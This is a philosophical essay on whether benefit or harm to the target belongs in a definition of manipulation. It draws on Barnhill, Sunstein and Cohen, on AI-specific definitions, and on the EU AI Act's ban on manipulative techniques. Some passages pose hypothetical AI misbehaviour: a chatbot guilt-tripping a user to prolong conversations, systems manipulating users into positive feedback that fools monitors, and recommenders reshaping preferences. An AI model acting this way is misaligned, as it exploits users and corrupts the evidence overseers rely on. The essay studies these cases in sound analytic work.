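The debate about nudges suggests that many philosophers already separate benefit from manipulation. Nudges are meant to help people make better choices, yet people still argue about whether they are manipulative. Several contributors, including Sunstein, have argued that nudges can sometimes be justified even when they manipulate, which assumes that a beneficial influence can be manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that few philosophers, if any, hold that manipulation is wrong only when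 and because it harms the target. This is evidence of how philosophers use the word, and they could be using it badly. But anyone who thinks so has to explain why showing that a nudge is good for people has not ended the argument.

The entry also describes a version of the story in which Tonya is a captured terrorist and Irving is an FBI interrogator. She has hidden a bomb in a city and wants to keep its location secret until it explodes. If Irving manipulates her into revealing where it is, he saves many lives, but he does not do it for her benefit, and she may gain nothing. Most people would think him justified, but nobody would conclude that he didn't manipulate her because so many people survived.

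If a benefit to strangers can justify manipulation without making it something else, a benefit to the target should be able to do the same. Someone whose definition excludes influences that help the target must still explain why manipulating the bomber is permissible. Once she explains this by weighing the good an act does against what is wrong with it, she can explain the case of the abusive partner the same way and no longer needs the exclusion.

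One reply is that the target's own benefit is special. On this view, manipulating someone means using her, and Irving isn't using Tonya when he helps her do what she had already decided to do.

### The process and its results

Massimo Renzo's account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, answers this reply. He holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons. The manipulator may get her to do something she has no good reason to do, or to do the right thing for the wrong reason. Tonya has an excellent reason to stay away from her partner, which is that he is dangerous. But if Irving's guilt trip works, she makes the right choice because she would feel she was letting Irving down, not because her partner is dangerous.

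Renzo thinks this is a way of using a person. The manipulator relies on his target's ability to reason, rather than disabling it, and makes it serve his purposes. He uses her even when he wants to help her get what she is pursuing, because he still imposes that end on her instead of treating her as free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

This is more convincing for the student, who never chose the course, than for Tonya, whom Irving is holding to her own decision. To include Tonya, Renzo has to say that she was entitled to reconsider even if going back would have been a terrible mistake, which many people would accept.

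It is harder to say whether acting for the wrong reason is bad in itself or only because it is unreliable. If guilt is all that keeps Tonya away, she may go back when Irving moves to another city. She would be safer if she understood the danger. If unreliability is the problem, the process is bad because of its likely results, so benefit to the target matters after all. We can test this by supposing that the guilt would keep her away for life. If Irving still did something that needs justifying, the fault is in the process. Some people will object less to this version, which suggests that part of their original objection was to the risk that she would go back.

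The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises another difficulty, which is that there are several kinds of reason. If the relevant reasons concern what is good for Tonya, we have to know what is good for her before we can tell whether Irving interfered with her response to them. If they are the considerations she takes to be important, we don't need to know what is good for her, though she may be badly wrong about them.

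In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), the first chapter of his book, Sunstein proposes that manipulation is influence that does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice, though he does not claim that this covers every case. His definition does not depend on identifying the right reasons. It also ignores benefit to the target, because a person can fail to respect someone's capacity to choose and still leave her better off.

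An experiment that Sunstein describes at the start of the chapter shows the effect of leaving benefit out of the definition. In 2012, Facebook's data scientists altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week, showing some users fewer posts with positive words and others fewer posts with negative words. Each group went on to write fewer posts of the kind it had seen less often. The experiment caused widespread alarm. What people write is only indirect evidence of how they feel, but suppose the users who saw fewer negative posts really did become a little happier. If manipulation had to harm its target, Facebook could have manipulated only the users who saw fewer positive posts. On Sunstein's definition, whether Facebook manipulated users depends on whether altering their feeds respected their capacity for reflective choice, and the answer seems to be the same for both groups.

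The way someone is persuaded can be at fault even when they end up believing something true. Breakey (2023) describes an argument in which Anna gives Bob accurate and relevant reasons for a conclusion she believes, but deliberately withholds facts that she thinks would mislead him. Breakey argues that Anna has manipulated Bob even if she has helped him reach the truth. Bob did not know that Anna had selected the evidence he was weighing.

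El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, build the distinction between process and result into a definition for AI systems. For them, a system's output is manipulative if it meets three conditions:

1. It is likely to convince users to shape, reinforce or change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
2. It does this by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
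3. It does this in ways likely to subvert or degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of their decision-making.

None of these conditions is about whether the user ends up better off. The first and third concern what is likely, so a tester can also classify a message before anyone has acted on it.

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm, as Akbulut and colleagues do. Both groups hold that manipulation always does process harm but may not lead to outcome harm. Outcome harm can also occur without manipulation. For example, a system might use sound arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily, and she might then develop an eating disorder.

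They concentrate on the process for several reasons. Outcomes vary from person to person. Advice to count calories, for example, may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. People also agree more widely that manipulative processes are harmful than that some outcomes are. Outcomes have many causes, which makes them harder to trace and prevent, and technology companies had already focused mostly on outcomes. Finally, people who cannot reason well are more likely to choose badly, so preventing process harm should also prevent much outcome harm.

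These are good reasons for a company to look at process, but most of them are about where to direct effort and would apply even if manipulation had to end badly by definition. The last reason is also a prediction about what usually happens, and it may not hold for a manipulator who knows his target's interests well and cares about them. Process can also be hard to judge, as in El-Sayed and colleagues' example of a fitness coach who cites scientific evidence for exercise and also shames a client about his body.

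Calling the fault in the process a "harm" also implies that the student lost something when her teacher manipulated her, even though she gained overall. So although the definition ignores whether the target benefits on balance, the theory behind it still assumes one kind of loss in every case. Someone who thinks the student lost nothing could keep the three conditions and call the fault a lack of respect instead.

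### The precautionary argument

*Alignment of Language Agents* gives a different kind of reason for ignoring benefit. Kenton and colleagues were writing for people who build and monitor AI systems that communicate in language, and who need to detect certain behaviour before they can decide what to do about it. To illustrate the paper's definition, suppose a company trains a chatbot to keep conversations going. A user says goodnight, and the chatbot replies that it will be terribly lonely without her. She feels guilty and stays for another half hour.

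She registers the message and responds in a way that benefits the chatbot, since longer conversations score better on the objective the company trained it to pursue. Whether the message was manipulative then depends on whether her response had at least one of the three causes in the definition:

- **Bypassed deliberation.** She might keep typing out of a habit that the chatbot has trained into her, without deciding to stay.
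- **A faulty mental state.** Her guilt would count if the chatbot has no feelings to hurt.
- **Pressure.** The chatbot might threaten to stop talking to her altogether if she leaves now.

The definition leaves out whether the half hour was good for her. Perhaps she was lonely too, and slept better for the company.

The definition requires that the system benefit, which excludes mere errors. Errors have too many causes for designers to prevent them all, but designers do control what their system gains from. This is also why the definition can include the system's benefit and leave out the user's. A designer can often look up a system's objective, but there is no such record of what is good for the user. The definition doesn't require the system to intend anything, because it is hard to say what an AI system intends.

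If a definition requires the manipulator to benefit, a chatbot that learned guilt trips from its training text and gained nothing by using them would not count as manipulating anyone, even though its users might feel just as guilty as if it had gained something.

Kenton and colleagues give their fullest explanation for ignoring the human's benefit when they discuss deception. They count white lies as deceptive because they would rather know whether a system's statements are true, even when a false one helps someone. They add that a system should usually be able to provide the benefit without deceiving anyone. If a system can usually also help without manipulating anyone, we lose little by flagging the beneficial cases. Where honest methods don't work, as perhaps with Tonya, flagging the behaviour doesn't commit anyone to stopping it. Kenton and colleagues want to know when manipulation occurs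 so that people can reduce it "if appropriate".

A further reason for precaution is that a system might manipulate people into giving it more positive feedback, a danger Kenton and colleagues discuss. Developers often judge whether a system is helping people by asking them, so if the system can manipulate their answers, the evidence that they benefited may itself be a product of manipulation. A monitor that ignored manipulation whenever users reported benefiting would miss the systems that were best at producing such reports. Kenton and colleagues suggest that someone who has not been talking to the system might evaluate its behaviour instead. That person could look for guilt trips and threats in the transcript without knowing whether the user had benefited.

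This argument supports the stipulation only for purposes like monitoring, where a missed case is worse than a false alarm. The stipulation also makes the definition cover many influences that people would not ordinarily call manipulation, a problem Kenton and colleagues acknowledge.

### Why manipulation can be wrong without harm

Harm is the most obvious explanation of why manipulation is wrong, so critics of the second stipulation can object that a definition that omits harm cannot explain why people condemn manipulation.

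Defenders can answer that the way manipulation works counts against it even when it does no harm, and that harm makes it worse. This fits how people tend to rank cases. It seems worse to manipulate a student into ruinous debt than into a useful course, and worse to manipulate her into the course than to persuade her honestly to take it.

The answer depends on what sort of wrong manipulation is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes several views. On one, manipulation is always pro tanto wrong, so there is always some reason against it. On another, it is only presumptively wrong, so we should assume it is wrong unless something about the situation defeats that assumption, in which case there is no reason against it. Marcia Baron (2014) defends a combination of the two, on which some manipulation, such as trickery in games, is exempt and all other manipulation is pro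 tanto wrong.

| View | Manipulating the captured bomber | A feint in football |
|---|---|---|
| Always pro tanto wrong | There is a reason against it, but saving lives outweighs it | There is a reason against it, but other reasons outweigh it |
| Only presumptively wrong | There is no reason against it | There is no reason against it |
| Combined view | There is a reason against it, but saving lives outweighs it | There is no reason against it |

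Parmer, in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, distinguishes two ways that manipulation can escape a verdict of wrongness. It is an exception if the moral reason against manipulating is outweighed, and an exemption if that reason is undercut. One test is whether it would have been morally better to get the same result without manipulation. If the interrogator could have learned where the bomb was by asking politely, he should have asked, so manipulating the bomber is an exception. But nobody thinks a footballer's goal would have been morally better if she had scored it without a feint, so the feint is an exemption. The combined view gives the more plausible answer in both cases.

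By the same test, Tonya's case with the abusive partner is also an exception, because an honest conversation would have been better if it had worked.

This leaves open what counts against manipulation. Sunstein gives two answers in *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025), the second chapter of his book. The Kantian answer is that manipulation deprives people of agency and insults their dignity. The welfarist answer, which concerns how well people's lives go, is that manipulation replaces the choices of those who probably know most about their own lives with the choices of outsiders who probably know less. On the welfarist answer, harm can explain why we care about manipulation without being part of its definition, because manipulation may tend to make people worse off even if this student gained. But this answer is weaker when the manipulator knows more than the target, as a doctor or a platform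 with data on millions of similar users might.

The Kantian answer has critics as well. Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that manipulation usually depends on its targets making their own choices, so it does not deprive them of autonomy. She added that autonomous people would not reject all manipulation, since courtship often involves a good deal of it. Defenders of the autonomy view can reply that people who act on false information are less able to achieve their chosen ends, and so lose some autonomy even if the choice is theirs.

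Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, rejects the assumption that manipulation has a wrong of its own. On her view, wrongful manipulation is wrong because it infringes some other right. If so, the critics ask too much of a definition, since no definition of manipulation could explain by itself why manipulation is wrong. But Gibert's view works only if every wrongful case infringes a right that we have independent reason to believe in, and it is not obvious which right the teacher infringed by mentioning the student's brother. Parmer replies in *Manipulation in Work and Play* that the more important question is whether manipulation is wrong by default. Gibert's counterexamples come from legal advocacy, negotiation and games, and Parmer argues that the morality of manipulative tactics in these areas is disputed.

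Shlomo Cohen goes further in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*. He argues that manipulation is not even pro tanto wrong, because no feature that would make it wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. He also denies that it is inherently bad. He thinks manipulation helps people cooperate and understand one another where rational persuasion would fail or make things worse. For example, a host might put a nervous guest at ease by laughing a little too hard at his jokes.

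Cohen's argument does not refute the second stipulation, but it makes the reply to the critics depend on how broad the definition is. If the host manipulates his guest, then some manipulation has nothing wrong with it, and a fault in the process cannot explain why manipulation is bad in general. Sunstein could keep that explanation by narrowing the definition and saying that the host does not manipulate his guest, because he shows no disrespect for the guest's capacity to choose.

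Kenton and colleagues need a broad definition because they want to know if a chatbot laughs too hard at its users' jokes, at least when it gains by doing so. They can use one because they take no position on whether manipulation is always wrong. But for the same reason, if a monitor using their definition reports that a chatbot has manipulated someone, that report alone is not grounds for blaming the company that built it.

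## The case for making harm or self-interest part of the definition

A host who laughs too hard at a nervous guest's jokes does the guest a favour, and many people would hesitate to call this manipulation. One way to exclude such cases is to require that manipulation work against its target's interests. On Anne Barnhill's 2014 definition, for example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, to manipulate someone is to influence her beliefs, desires or emotions directly, so that she falls short of the ideals for them in ways that are "typically not in her self-interest", or likely not to be in her self-interest in the present context.

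The ideals come from Noggle's 1996 account. Roughly, a belief should be true and relevant to the decision, a desire should match what the person thinks she has most reason to do, and an emotion should draw her attention to what matters most. Barnhill added the clause about self-interest because she thought someone can make a person fall short of these ideals without manipulating them.

### The cases behind the clause

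In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, a draft of the published chapter, Barnhill describes the cases that led her to the clause. In one, a political adviser wants a hesitant president to approve several harsh policies, including the invasion of a country. He tells the president that decisions that look tough will make him popular and get him re-elected, and the president approves the policies for that reason. Invading a country to win an election is grossly selfish, so the president's motives fall well short of the ideal, and Barnhill stipulates that the adviser recognizes this. She still thinks the adviser has only given him information and advice.

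Barnhill compares the president with Janice, who has booked a holiday in Brazil. Janice's father thinks the trip costs too much, but he repeatedly tells her that he and her mother will be sick with fear. Janice feels far more guilt than the situation warrants and cancels. Barnhill has no doubt that her father manipulated her. Yet Janice feels too much guilt and gives her own interests too little weight, while the president has the opposite fault.

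The obvious explanation is that the president's fault serves his interests and Janice's does not. Barnhill therefore considered saying that an influence is manipulation only if the target ends up acting against her best interests. She rejected this because of an example in which a patient stubbornly refuses his heart medicine until a nurse asks him flirtatiously whether he is going to make her beg. He smiles and takes it. The medicine greatly reduces his risk of another heart attack, but Barnhill thinks the nurse manipulated him.

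Barnhill next tried exempting any influence that makes someone more self-interested. This exemption rightly does not cover the nurse, whose flirting does not make the patient care more about himself. But some motives serve a person's interests without being self-interested. Suppose the adviser thinks the president is not trying hard enough to win. The president went to Yale and feels an intense malice towards Princeton graduates, so the adviser reminds him that his opponent went to Princeton. Barnhill thinks this is manipulation if the malice is a hot emotion that the president cannot fully control, but not if it is cold and under his control. She explains that controlled malice is likely to serve him well, while uncontrolled malice typically makes people act in ways they regret, which is why the definition includes the word "typically".

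In the last case, the adviser is secretly working for the opponent. He knows that voters will notice the president's malice in a debate and stop supporting him, so he mentions Princeton to bring it out. The malice is the controlled kind, but here it will probably cost the president the election. Barnhill thinks the adviser manipulates him, and she added the part about the present context to include this case.

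| What the influencer uses | Typically against the target's interests? | Likely to be against them here? | Manipulation, according to Barnhill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janice's guilt | Yes | Unclear, since she saves money | Yes |
| The patient's response to flirting | Yes | No | Yes |
| The president's wish for re-election | No | No | No |
| His controlled malice, with a loyal adviser | No | No | No |
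| His uncontrolled malice, with a loyal adviser | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| His controlled malice, with a disloyal adviser | No | Yes | Yes |

An influence falls outside the definition only if the answer in both middle columns is no. Some accounts of Barnhill's view miss this. *Interpersonal Manipulation* and *Manipulation and Influence*, a thesis that defends a version of Noggle's account, both describe her as requiring that manipulation go against the target's self-interest. On that reading, the nurse would not have manipulated her patient.

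Her clause is therefore less opposed to the second stipulation than it looks. An influence can benefit its target and still be manipulation. But she still takes the target's interests into account. The loyal and disloyal advisers say the same thing to the same man, and she counts one of them as manipulating him because of the likely effect on his prospects.

### Acting against someone's will

Goodin's test, whether deception goes against the target's putative will, also involves a loss to the target, but the loss concerns her will, not her interests. The difference does not matter in ordinary cases. The driver who wanted to go to Pinsk would have chosen the other road and had a better evening, so the man at the fork acted against both her will and her interests.

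Whether an act is manipulation by Goodin's test does not depend on whether it harms the target. Suppose the nurse instead tells the patient that the heart pills are vitamins. She has deceived him into doing what he had refused to do, so Goodin's test counts this as manipulation, even though the pills are good for him. Now suppose a man has already decided to bet his savings on a horse, and a friend who wants company at the races tells him, falsely, that it has never lost. The friend has encouraged him to ruin himself, but Goodin's test does not count this as manipulation, because the man does what he would have done anyway.

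Goodin's test therefore satisfies the second stipulation, since it does not depend on whether the target ends up better or worse off. It would suit someone who thinks that manipulation must go against its target in some way but does not want to say what is good for her. However, the test is hard to apply because a person's will can be divided. Tonya has decided to leave her partner but is tempted to go back, so Irving's guilt trip is contrary to her will only if we treat the temptation as her will. Barnhill raises a different objection to Goodin, that manipulation need not be deceptive. Janice may know exactly what her father is doing and still feel guilty enough to cancel.

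### Does ignoring benefit let in too much?

Supporters of an interest clause can also argue that definitions without one include too many harmless influences. Kenton and colleagues' definition, for example, may cover jokes and smoking warnings. Carroll and colleagues give another example, stories that play on the emotions.

According to Carroll and colleagues, some researchers, including Evans and Kasirzadeh, go further and propose classing all intentional influence on people as manipulation, whether or not it does harm. The proposal is meant to spare designers from having to separate harmful influence from harmless influence, which requires judgements about people's beliefs and preferences that will often be politically controversial.

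Carroll and colleagues object that almost any AI system that interacts with people influences them, so the proposal would also cover useful systems like their program for ordering mathematics exercises. Suppose a student who uses it is convinced she cannot do algebra. The program starts with problems she can solve, and she comes to believe that she can do algebra, so she attempts harder ones. Changing that belief is part of the program's purpose, and the student may have signed up for it, but the proposal would count it as manipulation.

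This is a good objection to the proposal, but it gives less support to adding an interest clause. The proposal ignores both how an influence works and whether it helps, and a definition could include the first without the second. The student's new belief is true, and she acquired it by solving problems. Suppose a rival program gives her only easy problems, so that she wrongly believes she is improving and keeps paying for it. Only the rival program misleads her about her ability, and we can see that without working out how either program affects her life.

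We can test the other examples by asking whether our answer would change if the influence did some harm. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, mentions people who smile at a clerk to get better service or dress smartly for a job interview. They are trying to make an impression without giving any reasons, but we would not normally call them manipulative. If this were because they do no harm, we should change our minds when they do. Suppose the smartly dressed candidate gets the job and turns out to be terrible at it. The employer is worse off for having been impressed, but she would hardly say that he had manipulated her by wearing a suit. Cohen's explanation is that people expect candidates to dress well, and that turning up in whatever they liked would be silly and might be disrespectful.

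The same goes for jokes. Someone telling a joke often misleads his listeners for a few seconds, but they expect this, and he soon reveals the trick. A joke that spoils somebody's evening is a bad joke, but it still isn't manipulation.

People often disagree about whether a sad film is manipulative. Barnhill thinks they are disagreeing about whether it makes viewers sadder than its events warrant, for example by adding mournful music. This explanation doesn't depend on the viewers' interests, so a film could be manipulative in this sense even if everyone who saw it enjoyed crying.

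Warnings about smoking are harder to use as evidence for either side. They are typically good for smokers, so Barnhill's clause excludes them. But *Manipulation and Influence* also excludes them, without mentioning benefit. Many smokers know the risks but hardly think about them, because the illnesses are years away, and a shocking picture makes their feelings fit the facts better. Hanna's condition that the influence must make deliberation worse excludes the warnings too. To choose between these explanations, we would need a warning that makes people think more clearly and typically leaves them worse off. An accurate picture of an incurable disease, shown to people who already have it, might be one. If it only frightens them, showing it may be cruel, but it does not seem manipulative.

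When a definition is too broad, the cause is usually what it includes about the process of influence. A definition can ignore benefit and still exclude the suit and the joke if it takes account of what people expect, and it can exclude the warning if it covers only influence that makes people think less well.

### Manipulation that people value

Sarah Buss and Shlomo Cohen both say that manipulation is often harmless or even good, but this is not an argument for including benefit in the definition.

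In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Buss calls manipulation and deception "often quite benign and even valuable". Her main example is romantic love. Suppose a man waits a day to answer a message from the woman he loves so that he doesn't seem desperate, then finds a reason to be in the café where she has lunch. If they end up happily married, it would be absurd to say he wronged her by doing these things.

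Cohen similarly denies that manipulation is inherently bad, because some of it is useful. He describes a father's ordinary morning. The father's small daughter will not change out of her pyjamas, so he tells her that dressing faster than him will show she is truly grown up. This takes so long that he is late to meet a colleague. He knows she easily feels slighted, so he sends her a slightly more dramatic account of the delay. On the stairs he manages a big smile for his grouchy landlord. Cohen counts all three acts as useful manipulation.

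If they are right, a moral judgement that ignores benefit will often be mistaken. It would be wrong, for example, to condemn the father as if he had swindled his daughter. But neither author denies that the father manipulated her. Both call these influences manipulation and deny that they are bad, which they could not do if manipulation had to work against its target's interests. Cohen says explicitly that he wants a purely descriptive concept. So although they object to judging manipulation without regard to benefit, their definitions are compatible with the second stipulation.

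Their examples become an argument about the definition only if we add the premise that calling an influence manipulation always condemns it. Then the father could not have manipulated his daughter, since he did nothing wrong. The premise has some support in ordinary speech, where "manipulation" is usually a criticism. But it is a very strong premise, because it also implies that manipulation is never justified, even when the interrogator uses it to get the captured bomber to talk.

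Even so, a definition that includes Buss's and Cohen's examples does not separate harmless manipulation from immoral manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if we call dressing up for an interview a harmless kind, we still have to explain what makes other kinds immoral. Benefit to the target is probably part of the explanation, and anyone who leaves it out of the definition should be ready to include it there. A regulator who adopted Cohen's concept and fined people for every instance of it would be making the mistake that he and Buss warn against.

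### Typical effects and particular cases

The word "typically" helps Barnhill's definition avoid some obvious counterexamples, but it also makes the definition hard to apply, because whether a way of falling short is typically bad for people depends on how we describe it. In one case, a patient takes his medicine because a nurse flirted with him. The nurse manipulated him if we describe him as letting flirtation decide what he does, which is typically unwise, but not if we describe him as letting a nurse's flirtation persuade him to take prescribed medicine, which is typically sensible. Barnhill needs the first description, but her definition gives no reason to choose it.

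She faces the same problem with the president. She divides his malice into hot and cold kinds because they tend to have different effects. We could also distinguish cold malice in politicians from cold malice in everyone else, or cold malice in close elections from cold malice in easy ones. The more narrowly we describe the case, the closer "typically" comes to meaning "in this case", and the original objection about the patient applies again.

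The word "likely" leaves open whose estimate counts. Suppose a loyal adviser thinks the president's malice will impress voters, but anyone who had read the latest polls would know it will repel them. The adviser has manipulated the president if we go by the polls, but not if we go by his own belief. In Barnhill's draft, the manipulator acts intentionally and the ideals are the ones he accepts himself. The published wording mentions neither his intention nor whose ideals they are, and she thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent on the second point.

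### Deceiving someone for his own good

*Manipulation and Influence* argues that a definition of manipulation should not require the influence to go against the target's self-interest. In its example, a heavy smoker believes in conspiracy theories. A friend who is worried about his health tells him that nicotine is a government drug that makes people easier to control. The friend does not believe this, but the smoker does, and he quits. According to the thesis, the friend has manipulated the smoker, even though quitting is in the smoker's interest.

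Barnhill can answer this more easily than the thesis suggests. In her draft she does not count simply lying to someone as manipulation, whatever its effects, though she admits that this exclusion may look ad hoc. She could therefore agree that the friend was dishonest and deny only that "manipulation" is the right word for it. But if he says nothing false and just leaves a conspiracy magazine open at the right page, still meaning to deceive the smoker, we need the interest clause to decide the case. The verdict then depends on how we classify the smoker's false belief. False beliefs about drugs are typically bad for people, which would make the act manipulation, but false beliefs that get people to stop smoking are typically good for them, which would not.

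The thesis also proposes a different explanation of the Princeton case. The adviser might think such a rivalry childish in herself but perfectly appropriate in the president. Then she is not trying to make him fall short of any ideal she applies to him, and Noggle's account can excuse her without mentioning his interests. This may be true of some advisers, but it doesn't explain the version in Barnhill's draft, where the adviser recognizes the ideals and knows that the president's malice violates them.

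A better reply to Barnhill concerns the first case, in which the adviser mentions re-election. He openly told the president something relevant to a goal the president already had, and that might be enough to make it advice, whoever's interests it served. A hypothetical second case tests this. A president is loyal to his old friends to a fault. His adviser tells him, truthfully, that signing a certain bill would please them, and he signs it, although it will damage his career. Such loyalty is typically bad for the person who has it, so Barnhill's definition implies that the adviser manipulated him. But this looks about as much like advice as the remark about re-election did. If so, openness, rather than the interest clause, explains both cases. Someone who thinks the second adviser was playing on the president's loyalty will disagree, and the case for the clause depends heavily on how many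 people share that reaction.

Cohen presents cases in which manipulation seems not to harm the target. In one, Michael has excellent career advice for Rachel and wants her to benefit from it. He plans to follow the same advice, but he has noticed that she always does the opposite of what he does. So he hides his plans by speaking in an unenthusiastic voice, and she considers the advice on its merits. Cohen thinks Michael is acting manipulatively, even though he has helped Rachel think more clearly and do what is good for her. Noggle and Barnhill would both have to deny that Michael is acting manipulatively, since Rachel does not fall short of any ideal. They could plausibly say that he merely removed an obstacle to her judgement. Cohen's case is therefore less decisive than that of the nurse, whom Barnhill herself counts as a manipulator.

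### Saying what is good for people

An author who includes self-interest in the definition has to say what a person's interests are. This is easy in the case of heart medicine, but harder in the case of Janice, who will have more savings but no memories of Brazil, or of a president who wins an election by starting a war.

In an example from Noggle's 1996 paper, which *Manipulation and Influence* repeats, Satan tempts Christ, who is fasting in the wilderness, by reminding him that he is hungry and could turn the stones into bread. Noggle counts this as manipulation. But if a person's interests are comfort and health, eating serves a hungry man's interests, and Satan seems to be doing what the adviser did when he mentioned re-election. Barnhill's clause would then keep the temptation from counting as manipulation.

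She could reply that keeping the fast is in Christ's interest because it matters so much to him. That is a reasonable view of interests, and on it Satan again counts as a manipulator. But the same view also applies to the president, whose case led her to add the clause. If he cares about justice, starting an unjust war may be against his interests in this broader sense, even if it wins him the election. She would have to know what else he cared about, and how much, before she could say that the adviser did not manipulate him.

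The best answer on Barnhill's behalf is that people make such judgements all the time without a theory of the good life. She develops the idea from Rudinow's suggestion that manipulators play on weaknesses. Flatterers use vanity, swindlers use gullibility, and people like Janice's father use a tendency to feel guilty. When we call these traits weaknesses, Barnhill argues, we mean roughly that they make a person likely to fall short of ideals in ways that are typically bad for her. Her definition then states more exactly something we already understand. The president's cold malice is usually more of a strength, but the disloyal adviser turns it into what Barnhill calls a contextual weakness, because it will hurt him in that debate.

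This answer also makes the vagueness of "typically" less of a problem. We often disagree about whether a trait is a weakness, and we are often unsure about the same cases the definition leaves unsettled. Barnhill was unsure about the president's malice before she had a definition, and her definition helps explain why. A law that imposed penalties would need a more precise definition, but a definition of an ordinary concept does not have to be more precise than the concept itself.

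The appeal to weakness may also explain why people resent manipulation even when it does them good. The patient is glad to be alive, but he may resent that the nurse knew a little flirting would work on him when medical advice had not. She used a trait that could just as easily have led him to buy a worthless remedy. This is an advantage over definitions that leave interests out, although their defenders can say that he resents her failure to reason with him.

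A definition that mentions self-interest still requires us to judge what is good for people. Barnhill lists tender-heartedness among the weaknesses that guilt trips exploit. A tender-hearted woman probably gives away more money and loses more sleep than she otherwise would, and people can easily get what they want from her. She may know all this and still think she has a better life than people who never lie awake over anyone else's troubles. To call her tender-heartedness a weakness in Barnhill's sense, we have to say that she is wrong, or at least that most people like her are.

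## How laws and experiments have answered the two questions

Legislators have to describe the influences they want to forbid even though philosophers still disagree about whether tender-heartedness is a weakness. Their descriptions must use terms that a regulator can apply to people it has never met. Researchers who test AI systems on volunteers similarly have to decide, before an experiment begins, what to count as manipulation and what to measure.

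### The EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" (English text at artificialintelligenceact.eu). The technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must thereby cause them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to them or to others. According to *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban applies only if all these conditions are met.

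The article requires that the target make a decision they would not otherwise have made, but it does not mention preferences. Suppose the streaming service uses an AI system to send its false message about the finale, and this deceives the viewer into watching an episode she would otherwise have skipped. The service does not break the article, because a slightly worse evening is not a significant harm.

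The article applies the word "manipulative" to the technique and makes harm a further condition of the ban, so harm is not part of what the Act means by manipulation. If nobody is likely to suffer significant harm, a company can use a manipulative technique without breaking the article.

The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (2025) give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Stopping is stressful and uncomfortable, but the Commission considers this temporary and outweighed by the benefits to users' health, so it does not expect significant harm. The article itself contains no balancing test, but the Commission in effect takes account of the benefit to the target when it decides whether she is likely to suffer significant harm. A court could disagree, because the guidelines are not binding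 and authoritative interpretation is a matter for the Court of Justice of the European Union, as the Commission acknowledged in *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*.

### Preferences and the drafting of the Act

In the Commission's April 2021 proposal, the provision that became Article 5(1)(a) covered only subliminal techniques that distorted a person's behaviour and were likely to cause physical or psychological harm. A separate provision banned systems that exploited vulnerabilities due to age or disability. In March 2023, Matija Franklin, Hal Ashton, Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong argued in *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods* that the proposal would miss much manipulation. They said that there was little evidence that subliminal messages work, and that the draft overlooked how AI systems affect preferences.

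They complained that the makers of recommender systems call people's behavioural tendencies their "preferences", although the two can conflict. A recovering alcoholic does not want anyone to offer him drinks, even if he would accept one. Behaviour also affects preferences, so a system that adapts to someone's clicks can change what she likes in small steps that add up to a profound change in her life.

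They distinguished three ways an algorithm might change what someone does. It might give her information that helps her decide better, briefly change her emotional state, or change her preferences so thoroughly that she becomes a different person. The algorithm's own data look the same in all three cases, since they record only what the system did and how the person then behaved. Telling the cases apart would take what they called a "science of preferences".

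They recommended that the Act cover non-subliminal techniques, regulate experiments that change people's behaviour without their consent, and treat measurable psychological differences as vulnerabilities if someone exploits them. They also wanted audits to look for mechanisms that change behaviour and preferences in the host's interest, and the Act to recognize harm to people's time and autonomy.

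The European Parliament proposed broader wording in June 2023, but it still referred only to behaviour. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, called this a loophole because a system might distort someone's preferences now but change her behaviour only much later, and until then a regulator would have no distorted behaviour to point to. They proposed that the Act expressly prohibit AI systems that purposefully and materially distort preferences.

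The final text met only some of these criticisms. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the text followed the Parliament in adding manipulative and deceptive techniques to subliminal ones. It also replaced "physical or psychological harm" with "significant harm", which can include financial loss. But the Act's article on these techniques does not mention preferences or name time or autonomy among the things a system might harm.

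The article sets no time limit, so the loophole is narrower than it looks. If a change in someone's preferences eventually leads her to a harmful decision, a regulator can try to trace the decision back to the system. *Manipulation and the AI Act* acknowledges that the Act covers harm that builds up over time, but expresses doubt that this coverage will stop a chatbot from worsening someone's mental health through months of seemingly insignificant conversations.

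The other conditions are a bigger obstacle. Suppose the dean who had Beth's values rewritten had used an AI system to do it. Beth knows all the relevant facts about her job and gladly works hard at it. A lawyer could argue that the system impaired her ability to make an informed decision by replacing the values she uses to decide. But he would also have to show that she was likely to suffer significant harm, and her new life may be as good as her old one. The article might therefore cover a large fraud that doesn't change what its victim wants, but fail to cover the clearest case of changing what someone wants.

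Adding the word "preferences" would help with Beth's case, but a court would then have to distinguish changes that "distort" a person's preferences from those that do not, such as a love of music learned from a teacher, and the proposal does not explain how.

### Consumer and platform law in the EU

Much of the AI Act's wording comes from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which governs how traders treat consumers. Under its general test, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to distort, the average consumer's economic behaviour. A practice materially distorts that behaviour if it appreciably impairs the consumer's ability to make an informed decision, so that he takes a "transactional decision" he would not otherwise have taken. The Court of Justice interpreted "transactional decision" broadly in *Trento Sviluppo*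 (2013) to include even the decision to enter a shop.

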